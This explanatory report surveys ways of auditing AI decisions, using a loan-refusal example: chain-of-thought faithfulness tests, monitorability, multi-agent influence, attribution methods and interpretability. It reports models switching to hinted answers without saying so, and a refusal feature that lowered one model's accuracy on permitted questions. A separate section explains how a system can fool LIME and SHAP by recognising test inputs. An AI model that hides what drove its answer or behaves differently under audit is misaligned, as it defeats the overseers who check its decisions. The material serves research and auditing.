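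Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent, so size was a poor predictor. The rates also varied considerably with the kind of hint.

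| What the hint claimed | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
| --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

If an applicant's file noted that an earlier assessment had recommended refusal, the note would resemble the hint in the top row, which models acknowledged least often. But Young ran each question without a hint only once, so some of the switches may have happened by chance.

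The same model can get very different scores in different tests. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints in Young's test, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the judge probably applied a looser standard.

The choice of classifier makes a large difference to measured faithfulness, even when nothing else changes. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. The measured faithfulness rate was 74.4 per cent with a search for telltale words, 82.6 per cent with the same search backed by a panel of three language models, and 69.7 per cent with the Sonnet judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel, at 98.9 per cent, and seventh with the Sonnet judge, at 68.3 per cent.

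Most of the disagreement concerned what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the panel method gave 97.3 per cent and the Sonnet judge 53.9. A word search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas the Sonnet judge looked for reasoning that relied on the professor's opinion. Similarly, a word search would count a postcode in a risk memo as disclosure even if it appeared only in the applicant's address and not as a reason for refusal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that existing tests capture different aspects of faithfulness and are not interchangeable. A supplier's claim that its model is "90 per cent faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier says which test and judge it used.

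Hint tests also cover only the factors that testers think to plant. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan experiment found unmentioned effects of religion and gender, used a method that generates its own list of factors to test. In hiring, loan and university admission decisions, it found biases related to Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing, which earlier manual studies had not covered. A lender that tested its risk analyst only for protected characteristics could miss an effect of how formally applicants write.

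### Removing and corrupting steps

A model's written reasoning can mention every relevant factor and still have no effect on the answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested for this by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. They tested 16 commercial and open models on up to six tasks.

The share of cases in which deleting a step from the written reasoning changed the answer ranged from 0.1 per cent, when GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive, to between 91 and 93 per cent, when two versions of DeepSeek-R1 solved maths problems. On 486 medical questions, Claude Opus 4.6-R wrote what looked like careful diagnoses, but deleting a step changed its answer less than 2 per cent of the time.

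Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative if it neither improves accuracy nor contains steps that affect the answer. They distinguish this from scaffolding, where writing out the reasoning improves accuracy but no particular sentence matters. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2 per cent of the maths problems when it had to answer directly and 96 per cent when it could write out its reasoning, yet deleting a sentence changed only about 1 per cent of its answers.

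A model can score low even if it used its written reasoning. If the applicant's income appears in three sentences, deleting one leaves the other two. A model that still has the question in its input may also work out the missing step again. Basu and Chakraborty attribute high scores to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful reasoning. But they classified one model, Grok-4, partly by its behaviour because its developer had not disclosed how it trained the model, so that part of the argument is circular.

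Three models whose answers usually did not depend on any single sentence were more sensitive to deletions when a review contained conflicting signals, such as bad acting and a beautiful story. Deleting a sentence changed 28 to 35 per cent of their answers to these reviews, compared with 3 to 18 per cent when the review had only one signal. A loan file with a steady income and a short time in the job also contains conflicting signals, so the risk analyst's sentences may matter more than they would in the cases with the lowest figures. The lender probably cannot make them matter more by asking the model for better explanations. When Basu and Chakraborty told one model to explain why each step was necessary, its score rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 per cent.

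In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) instead took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model.

| Task | Accuracy before the change | Runs that followed the error |
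| --- | --- | --- |
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions from many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the easy problems, the model reached the right answer no matter what the altered step said. As tasks got harder for the model, the written steps increasingly determined the answer. Jia and Mu call reasoning that determines the answer "load-bearing".

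The original comparison was flawed because the researchers had changed numbers in the maths problems but inserted false claims in the other tasks. In further tests, false claims in the school maths problems misled the model in only 6.5 per cent of runs, while changed numbers in hard arithmetic misled it in 64.5 per cent. Difficulty therefore seems to matter much more than the type of error. The exact rates are less certain, because two human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24 per cent of runs in a random sample of the hard puzzles, while the automatic labels gave 44 per cent. The annotators' figure was still higher than the 15 per cent they found for exam questions and the zero for school maths.

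A second small model showed the same pattern. A third, trained to reason, followed far fewer errors, with no steady increase as difficulty rose. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a related contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy factual questions, the researchers could read the final answer from the models' internal values long before it was apparent in the text. On difficult science questions, the models appeared to work towards the answer as they wrote. The models changed course in their writing almost only in responses where their internal values also shifted sharply, so an auditor has some reason to take those written changes seriously.

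Jia and Mu see a dilemma in monitoring a model through its reasoning. The reasoning reveals little on easy tasks, and on hard tasks an error may reach the answer before the monitor can intervene. The second problem matters less for an audit, because the auditor reads the reasoning afterwards. If the loan file was hard for the risk analyst and the analyst's reasoning contains a wrong step, that step may well have affected the recommendation.

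But the experiment cannot show why a model wrote a step. The applicant's postcode could lead Analyst B to write that the income is too low, and B could then refuse the application on that basis. The refusal would depend on the written reason, but that reason would still misdescribe the decision because it leaves out the postcode.

### Resampling from each step

Deleting or corrupting a reasoning step produces text that the model might never have written. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the text as it is and measures how each step changes the probability of the final answer.

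Let s be the prompt and the reasoning up to a certain point, and a the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, arrives at the final answer it originally gave. Q(s,a) is the same probability once the step is in place. The importance of the step is the difference:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The researchers estimated these probabilities by having the model continue 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the original answer. In the loan case, suppose 30 of 50 continuations end in refusal when they start just before the risk analyst writes that the repayment is high for this income, and 48 of 50 when they start just after. Then V is 0.60, Q is 0.96 and the importance of the step is 0.36.

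Their main example is a model's solution to a competition geometry problem. At one point, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly and should check again. Later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences read like routine self-checks, but the first had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the second led the model to a wrong sign in the point's position and raised the probability from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

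When the true probability is 50 per cent, an estimate from 50 samples is typically off by about seven percentage points. The researchers therefore looked for lasting changes and called a step consequential only if they were at least 95 per cent sure it had moved the probability by more than ten points. In the responses they used for the main test, only 1.8 per cent of steps qualified.

The researchers then asked four language models to pick out the consequential steps by reading the text. Larger models were more accurate, but even the best scored only about a ninth of the achievable score on the benchmarks used for training, and about a sixth on a new one. Because the labels are partly noise, no model can match them perfectly, so the researchers set the achievable score by testing how well the results from half of the resampled continuations predicted those from the other half.

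Training judges for the task helped mainly with responses that ended in a wrong answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing scores about 0.02, the trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those responses, roughly half of the achievable level. On correct responses they scored 0.065 to 0.10, compared with an achievable level of 0.51 to 0.64. Du and colleagues suggest that wrong responses may be easier partly because the consequential step is often the statement of the final answer, which any reader can find.

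The reasoning came from small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which solved only maths problems, mostly with their extended reasoning mode switched off. The judge models had at most 32 billion parameters. A current frontier model might judge better, and the exact scores can't be assumed to hold for a lender's system. However, larger trained judge models did hardly better than small ones, which suggests that the text lacks some of the information a judge model needs.

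A step with zero importance can still be part of the calculation. If the risk analyst would work out the 29 per cent in every continuation, the step that calculates it adds nothing to the probability of refusal, although the memo depends on the result. Resampling finds the steps that settled the outcome when it was still open.

It can also expose reasoning that would pass a hint test because it mentions the hint, but that contains no step that affected the answer. Du and colleagues gave one small model 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. Without a hint, 58 per cent of its responses contained at least one step that affected the answer. With a hint, only 15 per cent did, because the hint usually fixed the model's answer from the start.

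More capable models may decide more cases before they write anything. In the maths tests, 24 per cent of responses were likely to be correct from the first step. Switching on the extended reasoning mode raised that share to 61 per cent. If the same happens with credit files, a stronger model could make better decisions, but an auditor could learn less about them from its written reasoning.

### The case for using incomplete reasoning as evidence

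Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. If a model can't solve a task without writing down intermediate results, a reader may notice them in the text. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) credits Emmons and colleagues with showing in 2025 that such tasks are easier to monitor. In the loan case, a risk analyst that needs to write out its calculation will write that it divided 700 by 2,400. Anyone who has the payslip can then see the mistake, even if the text leaves out much of what influenced the model.

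Monitorability is how well a reader can detect a particular behaviour from a model's written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that researchers should support claims about monitorability and faithfulness separately, because the text can reveal a behaviour without describing the whole process behind it.

The need to write is no guarantee, however. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves this with an equation in which X is the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property that the reader wants to detect:

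I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side measures how much a reader who already has the prompt can learn about the output from the reasoning. The right side splits this into what the reader learns about the property and what else the reader learns about the output. If a model needs its reasoning, the left side is greater than zero, but the last term may account for all of it. For example, the risk analyst's text could contain the whole affordability calculation and give no sign that the refusal broke a lending rule.

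*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defends models' explanations on the ground that they help people predict what a model will do in other cases, but it also includes an example where an explanation failed to do this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year and gave their occupation as the main reason, without mentioning race or marital status. When the researchers changed the person from white and never married to Black and divorced but kept the occupation the same, the prediction reversed. The example does not show which detail mattered, because the researchers changed both at once, but a reader who trusted the explanation would have expected the prediction to stay the same.

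An investigator can therefore learn more from what the reasoning includes than from what it omits. If the risk analyst writes that it marked the applicant down for their postcode, the compliance team has a strong reason to investigate. The team learns little when the text doesn't mention the postcode, because the models in Young's test failed to acknowledge about three in ten of the hints that had changed their answers.

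A model's stated reason can also be checked against its behaviour on other inputs. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a model's description of itself as a claim about that behaviour. If the analyst names the low income as decisive in the memo, the same analyst should recommend the loan when the income is high enough.

### Reasoning that the lender cannot read

A lender that rents a commercial model may never see its full reasoning, because some companies hide it or supply only a summary. The lender's trace then contains the finished memo but not the text that came before it. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) is about extracting the hidden reasoning of frontier models from outside.

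A model's written reasoning may be incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared open models' reasoning with their visible answers in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |

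GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained such words in 93 per cent of its cases, but none of its 819 visible answers did. Young searched for keywords, some as common as "source" and "pattern", and a long text is more likely than a short answer to contain one by chance. The true gap may therefore be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller before an auditor could treat the visible answers as a substitute for the reasoning.

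A summary does not solve the problem, because a person or a model has to decide what to leave out. Without the original text, the lender cannot corrupt a step or resample from it. The lender could ask the model to write its reasons in the visible answer and then delete sentences from them, as Basu and Chakraborty did, but the result would apply only to the visible text.

### One agent's reasons as another agent's input

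When a single model makes a decision, written reasoning that played no part in that decision may affect nothing else. In a multi-agent analysis system, another agent reads that reasoning. A reviewer agent can pass a file because of a risk analyst agent's memo, even if the memo misdescribes how the risk analyst reached its view.

In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) measured how influence on one agent carries over to later ones, using chains of three agents built on commercial models from 2025. Each agent judged whether a Taiwanese politician should face recall, on a scale from −1 to 1, and passed its verdict, confidence and written reason to the next. The first agent also received ten social media comments, most in favour of recall. The comments moved its verdict by 0.171 on average, and the third agent's by 0.078, although the third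 agent never saw them.

The written reason accounted for most of the influence. With the full message, the verdicts of the second and third agents drifted by 0.097 from the verdicts the same models reached without any comments or messages. The drift was 0.021 without the written reason and 0.067 with the reason alone. Some of those reasons probably still revealed the verdict, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the arguments.

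The comments made the first agent's reasons more negative in tone, but only 4.9 per cent of those reasons repeated a claim from the comments. An auditor who read every message would therefore rarely have found a claim to trace back to the comments. The tone of a harshly worded reference in a loan file could spread in the same way, through an income analyst's choice of words.

The later agents in this experiment had all the official evidence and partly returned to their own reading of it. The lender's risk analyst does not have the payslip, so it cannot return to its own reading of the income.

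Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated the reasoning an agent reads from the reasoning it writes. Three copies of a small open model answered a question, read one another's responses and answered again. In Qwen3.5-9B, the other agents' reasoning accounted for 69 per cent of their influence, and their bare answers for the rest. But when an agent changed its answer, its new choice was often fixed before it had written a word. The researchers tested this by forcing agents to answer before they wrote anything. Depending on the model, the forced answer matched the agent's later one in 48.5 to 65.4 per cent of the cases where the agent changed its answer. When agents reconsidered without seeing the others' responses, the figures were 12.6 to 35.4 per cent.

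An agent's reasons can therefore persuade the next agent even when they did little to produce its own answer. This also weakens agreement between agents as evidence. Batra and colleagues estimate how many independent opinions three agents represent:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. Three agents count as three opinions if they err independently (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where they had initially disagreed, three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent opinions after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone. If the lender let its analysts and reviewer discuss a file until they agreed, an auditor should treat their agreement as little more than one opinion.

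A reviewer that checks written reasons can also mistake a bad reason for a bad conclusion. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) asked a verifier agent whether the evidence supported a proposed answer to a question, and varied only the reasons given with the answer. Correct reasons hardly improved the verifier's accuracy compared with giving none. When the reasons contained factual errors, the verifier changed its verdict in 10 to 22 per cent of cases. Telling it to check the reasons raised this to between 34 and 55 per cent. Harmless rewording had almost no effect.

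The verifier also accepted reasons that it should have flagged. In one sample, human annotators rejected or marked as unclear nine of ten corrupted reasons that the verifier had accepted.

Zhang and Wu then asked the verifier to judge the answer and the reasons separately on 100 questions. When the reasons were corrupted, it still accepted 84 to 90 per cent of the answers but only 11 to 12 per cent of the reasons. A lender could likewise require its reviewer to record separately whether the file supports the recommendation and whether each reason in the memo matches the source documents.

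## Methods that test what drove a model's conclusion

The applicant wants to know whether the misread income caused the refusal, but the risk analyst's written reasons cannot establish this. Researchers can test it by altering either the application file or the numbers inside the model and checking whether the recommendation changes.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Access | Main weakness |
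| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual test | A file and altered versions of it | A small change that reverses the decision | Permission to submit files | Several different answers can be true |
| Feature attribution | A file and a baseline for comparison | A score for each factor | Permission to submit files, or for some methods the model itself | The scores depend on the baseline and the method |
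| Study of internals | A file and the model | A partial map of the model's computation | The model itself | It works for some inputs only and takes a lot of labour |

### The smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would have led to a different decision. For example, a lender might write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 800 euros more. To find this change, software submits altered versions of the application to the model and searches for the one closest to the original that reverses the decision.

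Suppose an engineer finds three changes to the applicant's file that would usually lead the risk analyst to recommend the loan. To rank them, the engineer has to put euros and months on a common scale. The table adds up the changes on two such scales.

| Change to the file | Size if 1,000 euros count as much as 12 months | Size if 1,000 euros count as much as 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income of 3,200 euros instead of 2,400 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
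| 16 months in the job instead of 8 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Income of 2,800 euros and 12 months in the job | 0.73 | 1.07 |

On the first scale, the smallest change is eight more months in the job, and on the second it is 800 euros more in income. All three statements are true of the same model, and the model does not determine which scale is right.

The lender can therefore choose what to tell the applicant. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the lender's interests may differ from the applicant's. A letter that mentioned only the 16 months would be accurate, but the applicant would probably wait eight months and reapply without ever learning that the file contained the wrong income.

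Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time, from contestability, which gives a person grounds to demand that the lender revoke the current one. Most work on counterfactuals serves recourse. Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in the data. The loan case shows why, since the search finds values close to the recorded ones even if the recorded values are wrong.

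One proposal is to let people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. A rejected loan applicant could do this without knowing what the lender had recorded. If the applicant entered their true details, including an income of 4,200 euros, and the system recommended approval, then either the lender's file must contain an error or the system must be inconsistent. Repeating the query a few times would help to show which.

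Altering a real file takes more care than changing one number. A payslip also lists tax and deductions, and a bank statement shows the salary deposits, so a tester who changes only the headline income may measure how the model reacts to a contradiction. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to discard altered applications that changed more than the intended factor. Some odd applications still got through, such as one from an applicant with a Hispanic-sounding name and a Hindu affiliation.

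### Dividing the refusal among its causes

Feature attribution gives each factor a score for its part in the result. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from a method for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed to it. For a factor i, the value is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, S runs through every set of factors that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. In the loan case, v(S) is the probability of refusal when the model has only the factors in S. The second bracket is the change in that probability when factor i is added to S. The first bracket weights each change so that the formula gives the average over every order in which the factors could be added.

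Suppose the refusal probability is 0.2 when the risk analyst has neither the applicant's income nor the postcode, 0.6 with only the income, 0.4 with only the postcode, and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Added by income | Added by postcode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Postcode first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Income gets 0.45 and the postcode 0.25, which together make up the full rise of 0.70, from 0.2 to 0.9. A large part of the method's appeal is that the contributions add up to the total change. A compliance team would have good reason to investigate a postcode that accounted for more than a third of the rise.

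The scores are easy to misread, however. Removing the income but keeping the postcode would lower the refusal probability from 0.9 to 0.4, a drop of 0.5, not the 0.45 that a reader might infer from the income's score. The score also can't be used to predict the result at 4,200 euros, because no file in the calculation contained that income.

Each combination of factors needs its own probability, and the number of combinations also doubles with each added factor. There are four combinations with two factors and more than a million with twenty, so software usually tests a sample and estimates the rest. For a language model, each probability is itself an estimate from repeated runs.

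### How the baseline and the method affect the scores

In practice, the tester replaces the applicant's real income with a baseline, such as the average income of all applicants, because the file must contain an income if the model's instructions tell it to assess one. The four probabilities above would come from files with the applicant's own details, baseline details or a mixture.

Now suppose the tester compares the applicant with people who also earn 2,400 euros but live elsewhere. Adding the applicant's income leaves the refusal probability at 0.6, because the baseline income is the same. Adding the postcode raises it to 0.9. Income therefore gets a score of 0, and the postcode gets 0.30.

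Both calculations are correct. One explains why the system refused this applicant when it would probably have approved an average one, and the other explains why it refused this applicant more readily than people on the same income. If a report gives the scores without the baseline, readers can't tell which comparison the scores explain.

Different methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes several families of methods for language models. Some delete, mask or replace a piece of text and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the text, which requires access to the model's internals. LIME samples many variants close to the original text, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's answers, and reports the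 weights.

Suppose a low income and a short time in the job are each enough on their own for a model to refuse an applicant. Deleting either one leaves the refusal in place, so a deletion test gives both a score of 0. A gradient method may also give both about 0, because small changes around these values make no difference. Shapley values assign half of the effect to each. An auditor who used only the deletion test might conclude that neither factor mattered.

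Scores for single pieces of text are also less informative when the decision depends on a comparison. The thesis gives the example of checking a claim against evidence, where it matters that the same name appears in both. The lender's reviewer similarly has to check that the recorded income matches the payslip before passing the file, and neither figure shows this alone. Some methods therefore score pairs of passages, which means many more scores to compute and read.

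### How a model can produce innocent-looking scores

LIME and the usual Shapley software test a model on artificial files, many of which look unlike any real application. One might combine an income of 2,400 euros with a rent of 3,500. A dishonest provider can exploit this by adding a component that recognises artificial files, so that the system decides by postcode when a file looks real and by income when it looks artificial. Most of the decisions the attribution software analyses are then based on income, and it reports income as the main factor.

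Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the technique in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. SHAP is a widely used implementation of Shapley values. Their classifiers discriminated on real data, while the explanations pointed to harmless features. An auditor can make this deception harder by using realistic test files and submitting them through the same channel as ordinary applications, so that the system has fewer signs that they are tests.

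A provider may be able to hide a factor from an explanation without changing the model. The lender can keep income out of the report by choosing a baseline of people with the same income as the applicant. It can keep the postcode out of a counterfactual explanation by searching only for changes in income and time in the job. An auditor should therefore set the baseline and the list of factors before seeing any results, rather than accept the lender's choices.

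### Why these explanations may not show that a decision was wrong

Even an honest explanation may be poor grounds for an appeal, according to Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They start from the lender's own standard:

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with features x will repay, τ is the lender's threshold, and a decision of 1 means approval. The lender does not know p(x) and cannot be certain of x, so it decides using a model's estimate and the recorded features. A decision is open to challenge on this standard if it differs from d(x).

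Suppose a counterfactual test shows that the system would refuse someone with an income of 3,190 euros and approve an otherwise identical person with 3,200. The first person might object that such similar people should get the same decision. If so, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict means there is an error somewhere among similar files, but not necessarily in the disputed one. The objection can also be wrong, because a lender may properly treat some similar people differently, such as a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old.

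LIME provides weaker grounds still. If it gave income a negative weight, so that earning more appeared to hurt the applicant, the model would probably be estimating some repayment probability badly, but a wrong estimate doesn't always change a decision. A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions that almost always keep the decision the same, such as less than a year in the job. An applicant may be able to show that such a condition conflicts with a good reason for approval, but the conflict again shows only that the error is somewhere near the applicant's case.

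The paper names three kinds of evidence that, by a lender's own standards, should persuade it to reverse a decision. One is disagreement among models that the lender had equal reason to use. For example, if the lender repeated its training process 20 times, varying only arbitrary choices, 13 of the models might refuse an applicant and seven approve. Whichever decision is right, at least seven of the 20 models got it wrong, so the estimated chance that a model drawn from this process decides the case wrongly is at least 35 per cent. The calculation assumes that the recorded features are correct. It is also hard to apply to a rented language model, because the lender cannot retrain it, and comparing several companies' models would not satisfy the paper's definition.

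The second kind is a wrong feature value, which gives the applicant a strong case. The payslip proves an income of 4,200 euros. If the system would approve the file with that figure, the lender cannot uphold the refusal without rejecting its own model. To argue this, the applicant needs to see the recorded income and submit the corrected figure. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend a right to do both.

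Evidence that was not among the model's inputs can also justify overriding a decision. A student accused of cheating might present earlier drafts, and the applicant might show ten years of steady work in the same trade before the current job.

The paper's argument is narrower than its title suggests. A counterfactual test can show that income or postcode affected a loan refusal, though it may not prove that the refusal was wrong. If a rule forbids using postcodes, evidence that the postcode affected the decision matters whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

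### Tracing and altering a model's internals

Testing a model on altered files shows what it responds to, but not how it gets from the file to the answer. To study how, researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a place or a kind of word. A feature in this sense is part of the model's computation, not a detail in the application file.

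In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a substitute for parts of the model, built from features that people can more easily interpret. For a given prompt, software then draws a graph of which features contributed to others and to the next token. Complete graphs are far too large to read, so the software typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20 per cent.

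*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model at the time. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is stronger evidence than the graph alone because it changed the behaviour of the original model rather than the substitute.

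An engineer could try the same on the risk analyst by replacing its internal representation of a low income with that of a high one. If the analyst still recommended refusal, the engineer would look for another cause. Income could still be the cause, though, if the chosen features captured only part of how the model represents it.

Such tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The substitute model is also imperfect. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest substitute predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence. To close the gap for a particular prompt, they add correction terms that nobody can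 interpret.

The method also takes the model's attention as given. It could show that a low income contributed to a refusal, but not why the model drew on the income rather than a good repayment record. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work on explaining attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the user appeared to have a harmful purpose. The researchers found that features related to harm and refusal were steering attention away from the correct answer. When they suppressed a single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93 per cent.

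Labour is another obstacle, because a loan file may contain thousands of words. In 2025, people needed a few hours to understand a traced circuit even for a prompt of tens of words, according to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

### New findings on individual neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because neurons, the model's own small computing units, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Several groups challenged that view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a computation took no more neurons than learned features. They traced circuits directly on the neurons, so an auditor using their method does not have to train a substitute model.

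In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Only 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis, and the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

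Measurements from the same company, Goodfire, give the claim firmer support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. A second model, given written descriptions of the neurons, predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which made the test easier than telling two similar loan files apart.

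*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and a Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. However, the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong.

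The number of neurons involved matters as much as how readable each one is. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that, for each token, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. An auditor could understand every neuron behind a refusal and still have far too many to include in an explanation a person could follow.

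For a lender that adapts an open model, a more practical use may be finding out what the adaptation changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of adapted models with its counterpart in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that training had introduced. If training on past loans had taught the risk analyst to penalise certain postcodes, the same comparison might reveal it. The researchers had planted the behaviours they looked for, so the result does not show that an auditor would find one that arose by accident.

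Researchers can also look for concepts that a model could put into words but leaves out. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and found internal reasoning absent from the output. If the applicant's postcode appeared among these concepts while the model drafted a memo about income, the compliance team would have a lead to test. The postcode's absence would prove little, because the method captures only a small part of the model's processing.

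Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes near-term safety work over a complete account of a model's mechanisms. That work includes investigating which parts of the context drove a model's decisions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A lender should not plan on having a full mechanical explanation of each loan refusal soon.

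### From one model to a chain of agents

In a multi-agent analysis system, the tester has to decide where in the chain of agents to make a change. A test of the risk-analyst agent alone may correctly show that an income of 2,400 euros caused the recommendation. It cannot show that the figure was wrong, because the error happened before the file reached that agent.

Testing the whole system from the original documents has a different problem, because the payslip already shows 4,200 euros and the tester has nothing to correct. If the document reader reads it properly on the next run, the system may recommend approval without any change, and a search for the smallest change would find nothing. The tester needs to hold the misreading fixed and change the figure at the hand-over, as engineers do when they replay a run.

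Information can also reach an agent by more than one route. Suppose the risk analyst receives the income from the orchestrator and also reads the income analyst's rating, "steady but modest". A tester who changes the figure to 4,200 but leaves the rating alone gives the risk analyst conflicting evidence. If the risk analyst still recommends refusal, the cause could be the rating, the eight months in the job or the conflict itself. Rerunning the income analyst with the corrected figure removes the conflict, but the result then reflects both routes. An engineer who wants to separate their effects has to test all four combinations of old and new figure with old and new rating.

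Scores from separate agents do not combine into a score for the whole system. If income has an effect of 0.5 on one agent's rating, and that rating has an effect of 0.4 on a second agent's recommendation, multiplying the two to get 0.2 does not reliably give income's effect on the recommendation. The rating's effect may vary with income, and the second agent also receives the income figure directly. A Shapley calculation for the whole system avoids this problem but requires many runs. Ten factors make 1,024 combinations, so running each one 20 times would take 20,480 complete runs of the system for one applicant.

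Studies of a model's internals stop where one agent hands work to another. A graph covers the computation in one model, and the next agent, which may run on another company's model, receives only text. An investigator would have to trace each agent separately and use the provenance record to connect the results. None of these methods covers the loan officer's decision to sign.

### What an auditor can do through a commercial interface

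An auditor's access determines which methods are available.

| Access | What the auditor can test | What remains out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The record only | Whether figures and citations match their sources | How the system would treat a different file |
| An interface to the system | Whether altered files lead to different decisions | Gradients, features and neurons |
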